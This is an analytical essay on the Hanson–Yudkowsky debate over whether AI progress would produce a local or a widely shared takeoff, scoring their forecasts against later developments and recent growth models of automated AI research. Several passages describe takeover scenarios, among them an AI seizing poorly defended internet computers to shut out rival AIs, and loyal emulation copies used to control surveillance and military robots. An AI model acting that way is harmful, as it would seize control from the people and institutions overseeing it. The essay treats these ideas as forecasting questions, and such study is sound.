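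The importance of content does not rule out a runaway project either. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson discussed Cyc, Lenat's database of common-sense facts. He thought Cyc might eventually know enough to read and absorb everything people had written, learning faster the more it knew. He called such a "knowledge explosion" possible, though hardly inevitable and unlikely soon. A single project could never have produced all that knowledge, but it would not need to if its AI could read everything that others had written. Hanson's conclusion therefore also depends on rivals being able to do the same soon afterwards.

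### How quickly leads leak away

Hanson expected rivals to keep up for much the same reasons as in other industries. In November 2008 he wrote that the best competitor's lead grows when success depends on a few crucial choices or when one win helps a competitor win again, and shrinks when competitors can learn about one another's work, use the same standards or buy parts from one another. Farmers and the first industrial nations had gained much smaller leads than the first living things, whose descendants seem to have eliminated every other form of life. Hanson attributed the smaller leads mainly to information leaking much more easily than before.

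A project that keeps its improvements secret also gives up the income it could earn by selling them and use to grow. In 2014 Hanson added that feedback works outside the project too. If better software makes it easier to write still better software, the rest of the world's programmers also benefit from their own improvements, so feedback alone gives the project no advantage over them.

Yudkowsky agreed with all the factors on the list and added several. He said leads would also grow if competitors had very different designs, or if one could quickly use its output to improve itself further. He noted that many competitors can use the same good design, but an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers could keep other AIs out of them. The dispute was therefore about how strong each factor would be in AI.

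Yudkowsky thought leaks would not help people much, because even if AI systems traded improvements with one another, a human could not install a better algorithm for the cortex or faster neurons. This is a convincing reason to expect people to fall behind machines, but it doesn't show that one AI project would leave the others behind. Hanson disputed that second claim, asking why one AI's innovations would not soon spread to other AIs.

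Yudkowsky answered that minds with different designs might be unable to share what they had learned. In 2008, nobody who built a new AI system could buy a standard package of learned knowledge and plug it in. A chess program could use a database of past games, but it still had to do its own learning from them. He thought even AIs built by the same programmers might have trouble sharing knowledge. If two of them each formed their own concept of an apple and built further ideas on it, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages.

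Yudkowsky was right about the AI of his time, and the technical obstacle he found was real, but it affects only the direct transfer of learned content. People can't copy one another's neurons either, and they share knowledge well enough through speech and writing. Hanson also expected AI to settle on shared standards as it matured, as other technologies had done after starting out in many incompatible forms, and Yudkowsky did not show that this wouldn't happen.

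His emphasis on architecture also makes leaks more of a problem for a leading project, because the fewer insights a takeoff needs, the harder it is to keep them all secret. A deep insight into how to design a mind might fit into a short paper, so one employee who changed jobs could take it to a rival. Millions of learned skills are much harder to remember, although a thief could copy the file that contains them.

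Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, replied that a lead need not last long. Companies and armed forces often keep technical secrets for months or longer. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union partly because some of its scientists sympathized with communism, but it kept its secrets from Nazi Germany more successfully. Hanson answered that he had claimed only that human projects leak far more to one another than early humans leaked to chimpanzees, not that secrets always get out.

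Hanson still held these arguments together years later. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes his description of a local explosion, in which a small team finds a big innovation in AI architecture and applies it to its own system. *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) quotes him as saying that it is rare for advances to be very lumpy, for a technology to improve abilities broadly, and for one project to keep a powerful technology secret for long.

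A reader objected that lumpy and broad advances probably go together, since an AI that could improve itself might bring both. If each of the three had a 10 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. If half of all lumpy advances were also broad, it would be five in a thousand. Hanson's argument still holds after this correction, but multiplying the three rates as if they were independent does not give a reliable probability.

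### Jumps in growth

Hanson's other evidence came from economic history. He argued in his IEEE Spectrum article that growth had been fairly steady within each of three eras and had sped up abruptly between them.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering (population) | About 250,000 years | |
| Farming (population and output) | About 900 years | About 250 times |
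| Industry (output) | About 15 years | About 60 times |
| Possible next era (output) | A week to a month | 60 to 250 times |

The value for hunting and gathering is a very rough average. Hanson assumed that the population rose from about 10,000 early humans to 4 million over 2 million years, which is between eight and nine doublings. He also suggested two earlier eras, one for the growth of animal brains and one for the growth of the universe, but called them very speculative.

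The forecast of a week to a month in the last row doesn't follow from the numbers above it. Dividing 15 years by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives three months. Hanson probably took the forecast from his technical paper on growth eras, which used an industrial doubling time of about six years. Either way, the economy would double far faster than it ever has.

The change could also come quickly. If it were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, relative to the growth before and after it, output would begin to double every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth. Two years later, output might have grown a millionfold. Hanson thought the next jump might already be overdue. Comparing it instead with the era of brain growth, he put it at around 2075.

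He then asked what could cause such a jump. Because most sectors make up only a small part of a modern economy, even a spectacular advance in one of them would not be enough. Manufacturing, for example, made up less than 10 percent of US output. But about two-thirds of income in rich countries went directly to wages, so a machine that could do most human mental work would affect the whole economy.

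Hanson thought that emulating a brain was the most likely way to get machines that could do human work within a century. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars, but the millionth copy might cost only thousands. He gave three reasons to expect rapid growth. Firms could make new workers much faster than people can raise and train children. The cost of computing fell much faster than the economy grew, so the cost of workers would start to fall that fast too. And a faster-growing economy would spend more on improving computers, so they would improve even faster.

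He noted that all of this could happen if machines merely matched human workers on most important mental tasks, without becoming smarter than people. His forecast therefore includes an enormous acceleration and feedback from growth to better computers, but no sequence of ever more intelligent designs.

### Whether the past can predict the next jump

Yudkowsky objected to assuming that the pattern would continue after its causes changed, just as he doubted that technological progress would follow its old curve once computers did the research. He also thought it strange to predict that doubling would take a month without asking what the next big innovation would be. In his view, a series of drugs that each added five IQ points would surely change growth less than an AI that rewrote its own code.

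Hanson answered that his estimate averaged over all the innovations that might come next. He did not treat the pattern as a law, and gave a probability between a quarter and a half that it would not continue roughly as before. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* later questioned what rule of inference the forecast relied on. It argues that people predicting what a 100-megaton bomb would do to New York should work from the energy of the explosion and the economics of losing the region. These objections are strong against any precise date or doubling time, since the best evidence consists of only two jumps.

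Yudkowsky's alternative was hard to test. He divided history by changes in optimization, his term for the search for improbably good designs. He argued that ordinary innovations do not change the search process, that a few, such as sex or science, improve it, and that an AI rewriting its own code would improve it far more directly. Hanson inferred that the biggest jumps in growth should coincide with such improvements, and he thought farming and industry did not fit. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and what they wrote did little for agriculture. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution.

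Yudkowsky answered that Hanson had read too much into his account, that he had not been thinking about farming at all, and that growth in population or output was a poor measure of optimization. He wrote that his theory supported only loose, qualitative conclusions. Such conclusions are enough to support the claim that much faster minds would speed up progress, which Hanson accepted, but not to show that the acceleration would take weeks instead of years, or that one project would get most of the benefit.

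Hanson's doubling times do not show who would benefit. A world economy can double every month whether one company owns nearly everything or millions of companies share the gains. He based his claim about how the gains would be shared on who had gained from earlier jumps in growth. Britain led the Industrial Revolution and dominated much of the world for a time, but other countries copied its methods and caught up.

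Fast growth could make a similar lead far more dangerous. When output doubles every 15 years, a competitor who is one year ahead is about 5 percent larger. If output doubled every month and the leader could grow that fast by itself, a one-year lead would make it about 4,000 times larger. Hanson would say that no project could grow that fast by itself, because its customers and suppliers would have to grow too. His case against a local takeoff therefore depends much more on trade continuing during the acceleration than on the length of anyone's lead.

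### Leads in a race to emulate brains

Hanson thought few investors would risk a trillion dollars on an emulation project with a 1 percent chance of success, but that dozens of groups would try once the cost fell below a billion. He doubted that the first project to succeed would be much more than a year ahead of its rivals. It would still have to make its emulation cheaper, win regulators' approval and persuade customers to use it, and rivals might overtake it at any of these stages. The winner might make trillions of dollars, and its country might even dominate the world as much as Britain once had, but he did not expect it to take over.

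Shulman thought this ignored what copying would do to politics. A government could scan a few skilled and loyal experts, test copies of them for loyalty and then run millions of them. The copies would start out with exactly the same aims, which no human organization can achieve. They could monitor the population, control military robots and quickly improve their own software. Hanson doubted the copies would stay united, pointing out that twins fight and people who share an ideology split into factions.

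Hanson had a point about copies that go on to have different experiences. But Shulman's government would regularly replace its workers with fresh copies from saved files, and Hanson's comparison with twins does not address that. In 2014 Hanson conceded that emulations were a more plausible route to a sudden gain than ordinary software, because an emulation that almost works is of little use. So the route he considered most likely is also the one on which a single project might most easily pull ahead.

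### Caplan's objection and the label "economists"

Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason University, joined the dispute when the ebook of the debate came out. Writing on Econlib (2013), he agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence would develop gradually and in many places if it developed at all. But he was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible, and he gave two reasons to doubt it.

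The first objection was that smart people don't make themselves smarter. Adults with high IQs do not usually gain intelligence as they get older, and even intelligence researchers seem unable to raise their own. Some readers replied that people have no effective way to modify their brains, whereas a machine with access to its source code could rewrite itself. Others replied that people do become more capable, through study, better tools and better organization. The first reply is stronger because it explains why a machine might succeed where people had failed. The evidence from humans, like Hanson's evidence from firms, concerns minds that cannot redesign themselves.

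Caplan's other reason was that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. Like Modis's argument about S-curves, this does not show how high the ceiling is. Caplan ended by saying he would believe in superintelligence when he saw it. Another reader asked whether he would have taken the same attitude to the first atomic bomb.

Economists never agreed on these questions. James Miller, an economist at Smith College who also wrote for the 2008 debate, used a standard economic argument against Shulman: a firm with good prospects can borrow what it needs, so a rival's early profits would not keep it out of the race. But Miller also expected governments to spend trillions of dollars on emulation projects, and feared that the United States and China would take huge risks to win. Hanson objected that Miller was assuming a total war that someone had to win. Shulman replied that the borrowing argument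 works only while courts can enforce contracts and governments do not seize the firms.

Nordhaus (2015), a Yale economist, asked whether information technology would accelerate the growth of the whole economy. The answer would not settle whether one project could outgrow the rest. More recently, Trammell has argued that coordination problems could delay an explosion but that automated research would probably still produce one.

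Some people outside economics also expected broadly shared progress. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) predicted a "soft takeoff", in which many sectors of society respond together to gradual advances in AI, but it did not rule out a single project pulling ahead. The economists' view in this dispute is thus mostly Hanson's own. The label fits his method, since he said he relied most on ideas from the study of economic growth. Thousands of researchers had tested those ideas over decades on other cases, but not on a machine that could redesign itself.

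## The economists' predictions compared with what happened

Hanson's case against a local takeoff depended on expectations about how people would build AI, many of which can be compared with later events. In 2023, one reviewer read through the roughly 700 pages of his debate with Yudkowsky, picked out the predictions that seemed testable, and asked whether the outcomes would have surprised Hanson's followers or Yudkowsky's more. The reviewer concluded Hanson had probably done a little better. Others who knew the debate disagreed about several items, usually because they interpreted the predictions differently.

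### Cyc and the general learner

Hanson's clearest mistake was about Cyc, Lenat's database of common-sense facts. In his 2008 post "I Heart Cyc", included in the ebook of his debate with Yudkowsky, he praised "a knowledge base with a truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" and expected serious AI projects to import its contents if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat believed. Yudkowsky called most of Cyc "bogus". He suggested replacing all the English names in an AI system with meaningless strings and seeing what the system could still do. Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would play exactly as well as before. Cyc might still count, but a link between two meaningless strings would contain no information about engineers or their jobs.

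Cyc's owner claims it holds 25 million statements and still has customers, who can trace each conclusion to the facts behind it. But the developers of today's leading AI systems did not need Cyc, because their models learned everyday knowledge from text. Those models also face something like Yudkowsky's test, since the software turns words into arbitrary numbers before training starts, and they handle it well. By 2011, Hanson himself had written that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind.

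Hanson liked Cyc because he accepted Lenat's view that AI systems' lack of knowledge makes them slow to learn. That view has held up better than Cyc itself. Language models with broad knowledge can often learn a new task from a few examples. The mistake was to think that people would have to write the knowledge down one fact at a time.

Yudkowsky thinks language models proved him right on a larger point. In a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he said that Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist". GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, could translate, answer questions and write simple programs, although its developers had trained it only to predict text. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson had expected developers to train separate systems for many fields. He added that GPT-3 had a simpler design and generalized more widely than even he had argued AI systems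 would.

GPT-3 fits badly with Hanson's picture of intelligence as thousands of parts that each need separate improvement. It is less clear that Yudkowsky predicted it. He recalled arguing that people can design cars although no part of the brain evolved to do so, but the reviewer searched the book for this argument and didn't find it. Yudkowsky did predict breadth, since he thought a machine could not do humanlike research in biology unless it had a whole mind that could also learn other jobs, just as no economy can make toasters without being able to make light bulbs.

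The coding assistants of 2026 support this prediction of breadth, since the best of them run on general language models. But a broad system isn't necessarily a simple one, because its builders could have made it broad by joining thousands of specialized parts, which is roughly what Hanson expected.

### How many insights it took

In the live 2011 debate, Yudkowsky guessed that "about ten" insights separated the AI of the time from human-level AI, and said it might take only one or two important ones. Hanson expected AI, like Engelbart's tools, to need "thousands of small insights."

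Whether Yudkowsky or Hanson predicted better depends on what counts as an insight. The transformer, which eight researchers described in a 2017 paper, is a single idea that a textbook can explain in a few pages, and nearly all leading language models use it. By this measure, Yudkowsky did well. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has attributed GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 to a hundred little things rather than a few big ones, as Hanson would have expected.

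One critic of the review answered that GPT-4 differed mainly in computing power, and bet that somebody would match it with very simple code within two or three years. Developers of open models did match GPT-4 within two years. But their technical reports describe many adjustments to the data, the training procedure and the use of chips, so even this outcome doesn't clearly favor either side.

A local takeoff depends more on whether a small team can both find the insights and use them. Three people built AlexNet in 2012 and trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and its technical report credits hundreds of people. Small groups have kept finding important ideas, but building a leading system from them now requires a large company with many suppliers. This counts against the 2006 plan of Yudkowsky's institute, which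 asked donors for money to build a self-improving AI itself.

### Computing power and design

In 2008, Yudkowsky gave a "rough estimate" that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or maybe a 1996 one. In 2013, he expected "returns on algorithms to dominate" during an intelligence explosion. Hanson wrote in 2011 that AI succeeds "when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously".

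AlexNet fits Hanson's description closely. It was a type of network from the 1980s, and graphics chips let its builders make it much larger. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Even the lower rate multiplies it by about a million in ten years. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, it would have grown about 59,000-fold in the same time. On a logarithmic scale, computing power then accounts for between 56 and 59 percent of the combined growth. Hanson was right that hardware would matter enormously, but wrong to give new methods "only small credit".

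This split assumes that better algorithms and bigger computers contribute separately, which is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic progress has helped large models much more than small ones. To show what this could mean, they give an extreme case in which capability C depends on the quality of the algorithms A and on training compute T as follows:

C = min(A, T) × T

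Suppose A, the quality of the algorithms, is 100 and T, the training compute, is 10, so capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Doubling A changes nothing because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms, but doubling T raises capability to 400. If AI worked this way, a laboratory with excellent algorithms and a fixed number of chips would soon stop making progress.

But another possible explanation for the same evidence is that researchers found methods that work at large scale because they expected to have large computers. With no prospect of more chips, they would have looked for methods that suit small computers, and nobody knows how good those methods would have been.

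Yudkowsky's defenders made a similar point. One thought that a stack of modern papers would have helped researchers in 2008 more than a shipment of modern chips. Another pointed out that a trained language model can run on a laptop even though training it takes a data center. The reviewer replied that models small enough for a laptop were far weaker than the best ones and did not keep learning as a person does.

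Yudkowsky told Ngo that AI's dependence on huge computers reflected "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science". That might be true, and if so, his claim about what is possible could still be right. But the claim failed as a forecast, because predicting the course of AI in 2008 meant predicting what human researchers would do. Anyone who relied on his view would have expected small, clever projects to lead the field and would have been surprised by nearly everything after 2012.

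### Human knowledge and human brains

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much an AI would need existing human knowledge. Hanson said in 2011 that if people with better-designed brains lived alone in a forest, they would still be outcompeted by ordinary people, who could draw on everything their society had built up. Yudkowsky thought an AI with a good enough architecture could do without most of it.

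In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go without seeing any human games, and after three days of playing against itself it surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as support for his side, which he summed up as "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap". In a post that Dai and Crowley list among the later contributions to the debate, Hanson replied that the result was very weak evidence, since he had always accepted that narrow tools could make quick progress without much content.

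Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate unlimited practice for itself. More complicated games gave mixed results. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II started by imitating human players. OpenAI's program for Dota 2 learned by playing against itself, although people designed its rewards and scripted some of its choices. The reviewer mistakenly thought that it had needed human games too.

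Language models are stronger evidence for Hanson, because their developers train them on a large share of everything people have written. The technical report on Google's PaLM 2 credits 18 people for work on the data, more than it credits for the architecture. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, including better filtering of text and the expensive datasets used after the main training. If he is right, some of the gains usually credited to better design came from content. Training on problems that a computer can check fits Yudkowsky's view a little better, but developers still begin with human writing.

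Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Hanson's on whether AI or brain emulation would come first. Hanson thought emulation was slightly more likely, and Yudkowsky thought AI was. By 2026 AI systems were doing skilled work for paying customers, while nobody had emulated even a mouse brain. The reviewer gave Yudkowsky only modest credit because both men had stressed how uncertain they were about dates. The result weakens Hanson's detailed forecasts about an economy of emulated workers more than it weakens his view that the gains from machine intelligence would spread.

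### How easily advances spread

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that if AI projects kept using incompatible designs, any improvements one project made to itself "will definitely stay put, not spread". Hanson expected the designs to converge, as those of most new technologies do.

AI designs did converge. Most leading systems are now neural networks, and a large share are transformers, so a better training method often helps with text, speech and images alike. Strictly speaking, Yudkowsky's prediction was conditional, and its condition did not hold. But Hanson had correctly predicted that it would not hold, and that was the more important question.

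Predictions about transferring learned knowledge between AI systems are harder to score. Yudkowsky warned that two systems with the same design would still think in different languages. The reviewer disagreed because developers can merge some networks just by averaging their weights. Several people objected that this works reliably only when the networks share a starting point and part of their training.

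Suppose one network uses its first unit to detect edges and its second to detect color, and another network does the reverse. Both networks work, but averaging them produces two units that each respond to a mixture of edges and color, and the rest of the network can't use either. The units in a real network can be arranged in a very large number of ways, so two networks trained separately will almost never match.

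One critic of the review would therefore have given this point to Yudkowsky, noting that developers mostly train each new system from scratch and discard the old one. That is fair as far as exchanging the contents of their "brains" is concerned, but AI systems can learn from one another's outputs. Soon after GPT-4 appeared, hobbyists collected large numbers of its answers and trained small open models to imitate them. People learn from one another in a similar way, and Hanson's argument against a runaway leader requires only that rivals can learn somehow.

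The companies' leads have been short. OpenAI showed a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model, and described how it had trained the model. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 matched o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. Six months later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad within days of each other. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best models on its capabilities index by about three months on average, though this gap may have changed since.

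A follower of Hanson would have expected this close race much more than a follower of Yudkowsky. The race still doesn't test the central prediction, because Yudkowsky expected one project to break away once an AI became good enough at AI research. He has since written that his strong prediction applies to systems well above the level of John von Neumann, and that he is less sure about systems the further they are below that level. A close race before that point is compatible with his view, but also with many others.

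### What the scores are worth

The reviewer allowed for anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson, depending on how much weight each topic gets. Weighting Cyc heavily could produce a tie, but computing power strongly favors Hanson and probably deserves more weight, because a takeoff that needs enormous data centers is much harder to start in secret or finish in a weekend. One critic who reread the debate favored Yudkowsky instead. He granted that Yudkowsky had been wrong to dismiss large neural networks, but thought Yudkowsky's arguments were easy to repair and did not know how to defend Hanson's.

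A critic who reviewed Yudkowsky's wider record in 2022 credited him with developing many of the first arguments about the risks of AI, but said he had also made dramatic, overconfident predictions at each stage of his career. The critic thought that near-certainty about a fast takeoff had been unreasonable in the early 2000s because the arguments for it still had large gaps. The critic acknowledged from the start that the examples were cherry-picked, and later admitted that the post should have explained how they were chosen. An AI researcher replied that a mixed record comes with making large claims in a new field, and that quieter people look better only because they predicted less.

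Both complaints are reasonable, but a person's record is weak evidence of whether a particular prediction about self-improving AI is true. The two men also seldom named a date, a quantity or a result that would prove them wrong, which left later readers to decide how accurate many of their predictions were. The most accurate predictions were about technology in general, such as the convergence of designs, and those are the least relevant to a machine that does AI research.

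### The loop through company budgets

Hanson's emphasis on the wider economy has become more relevant for a reason that neither side discussed much in 2008. Better AI brings in money, the money buys computers, and the computers make AI better still. This loop can work even if AI contributes nothing to AI research.

The loop already exists for a single company. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. They also note that investors, rather than customers, fund most of the laboratories' spending. A company can therefore raise money with a new model before anyone has earned much from it, if the model leads investors to expect that the next one will be valuable. This dependence on investors also makes the loop fragile, because spending could drop if they changed their minds, even while the models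 kept improving.

In the earlier calculation, each point gained on Epoch's index led to a little under 0.6 of another point through AI's help with research. The calculation can also include the company's budget. If each point also lets the company buy 4 percent more computing power for both training and research, research effort rises by about 2.7 percent, because computing power makes up about two-thirds of that effort.

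| What one more index point brings | Further gain in index points |
|---|---|
| AI's help raises research effort by 9 percent | 0.59 |
| The company buys 4 percent more training compute | 0.26 |
| The company buys 4 percent more research compute | 0.17 |
| Total | 1.02 |

The total is just above 1, so progress would sustain its own acceleration, even though AI's direct help with research is too weak to sustain it alone. The 9 percent comes from staff, who probably overestimated how much AI helps them. If the true figure were 3 percent, the company would need to buy about 7 percent more computing power for each point.

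Tripling revenue in a year while the index rises by 14 points works out to growth of about 8 percent per point, which looks like enough. But better models caused only part of that growth, since companies also found new customers for the models they already had. If every company tries to buy more chips at once, chip prices rise and the same money buys fewer chips. Data centers also take time to build, so Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the loop through software. They leave a proper estimate of the combined loops to future work.

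Spending also can't keep growing much faster than the economy. If it started at one percent of world output and tripled every year while output stayed the same, it would exceed world output in a little over four years. Cunningham and colleagues mention that AI research could "run out of GDP" in this way. The loop can then continue only if AI makes the rest of the economy grow faster too.

### When the whole economy is in the loop

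In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) worked out the conditions for explosive growth, which they define as growth faster than exponential. Their model divides the economy into sectors and has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

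A two-sector example shows how this works. Suppose that making AI software one percent better raises the speed at which it improves by 0.7 percent. Its growth rate then falls over time, so software can't sustain an acceleration alone. Suppose the same is true of chips, but that each sector also helps the other. One percent better chips raise the speed of software progress by 0.4 percent, and one percent better software does the same for chips. If both improve by one percent, both speeds rise by 1.1 percent and growth accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues explain that with many sectors, the test for acceleration is whether the largest eigenvalue of the full table of such effects, which measures their combined strength, exceeds 1.

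An objection that is correct about each sector can therefore be wrong about the economy as a whole. Even if research productivity is falling in software, chips and every other field that economists have measured, growth could still speed up if progress in each field helped the others enough.

In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. In growth models, a singularity means that output heads toward infinity at a finite date, which no real economy could do. The useful result is how little automation is needed outside software. A richer economy can buy more machines to take over the work, while the supply of human researchers grows slowly, so even a small automated share connects research to economic growth.

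The result depends on assumptions that critics have good reason to question. Nobody has fully automated software research. Davidson and colleagues find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, but people disagree about how fast it will advance. A model with smooth growth also leaves out the time it takes to build a factory or persuade a regulator.

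Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* roughly estimates a 50 percent chance that feedback through software alone would sustain accelerating progress, a 65 percent chance for feedback through better chip technology, and an 80 percent chance for feedback through the production of more chips. The chance that at least one would be enough would be about 97 percent if the three were independent, but they are not, because a mistake about how quickly ideas get harder to find would affect at least the first two. Chip production, which Forethought considers the most likely to work, is also probably the slowest, since it requires new factories.

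This research supports Hanson's claim that improvement depends on whole economies, but it doesn't support citing the economists as a reason to expect gradual change. Hanson expected output to double every few weeks, and in the model by Davidson and colleagues, links between sectors make an explosion possible even when no single sector could produce one.

Sharing ideas can have the same effect. Burtsev finds that improvements shared among organizations can make AI research as a whole self-amplifying even when no single organization's research is. Suppose each of ten laboratories turns one improvement into 0.3 further improvements of its own and 0.1 at each of the other nine. In isolation, each laboratory's gains would fade away. Together, the ten produce 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 new improvements for each old one. Leaks of ideas, which Hanson expected to stop any one developer from pulling far ahead,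 could therefore help cause an intelligence explosion that no single developer leads.

### Automated research inside a few laboratories

Hanson and the newer growth models mostly describe gains that pass through markets. Much of the AI research that laboratories automate never reaches a market, because a company can use a model in its own research without selling it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities are enough for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms. A few laboratories could therefore speed up greatly while output elsewhere hardly changed, leaving behind the customers and suppliers whom Hanson expected to grow with them.

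A short lead could matter much more under those conditions. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a company three months ahead needs about a quarter less computing power than its rival for the same result. If research ran ten times as fast, the same lead would let it use about a sixteenth as much computing power as its rival. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could lead to large differences in power. But rivals with automated researchers might also catch up ten times as fast, which would shrink the lead to days and leave the advantage about the same as at today's pace.

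Even the leading laboratory would depend on outsiders for chips, electricity and permission to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to at least 20 American data center projects being canceled in the first three months of 2026. Automated research weakens this part of Hanson's argument least, although depending on outsiders might limit a company's growth without forcing it to share what it had learned.

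Secrecy could affect the outcome more. DeepSeek caught up with o1 after OpenAI had shown that such a model was possible, and hobbyists could imitate GPT-4 because anyone could buy its answers. If a company kept its best research system to itself, rivals would have no outputs to learn from and might not know what to try, though they could still hire its staff or steal its files. Governments would also struggle to tell how far ahead the company was. Chan and colleagues make visibility into automated AI research their first priority.
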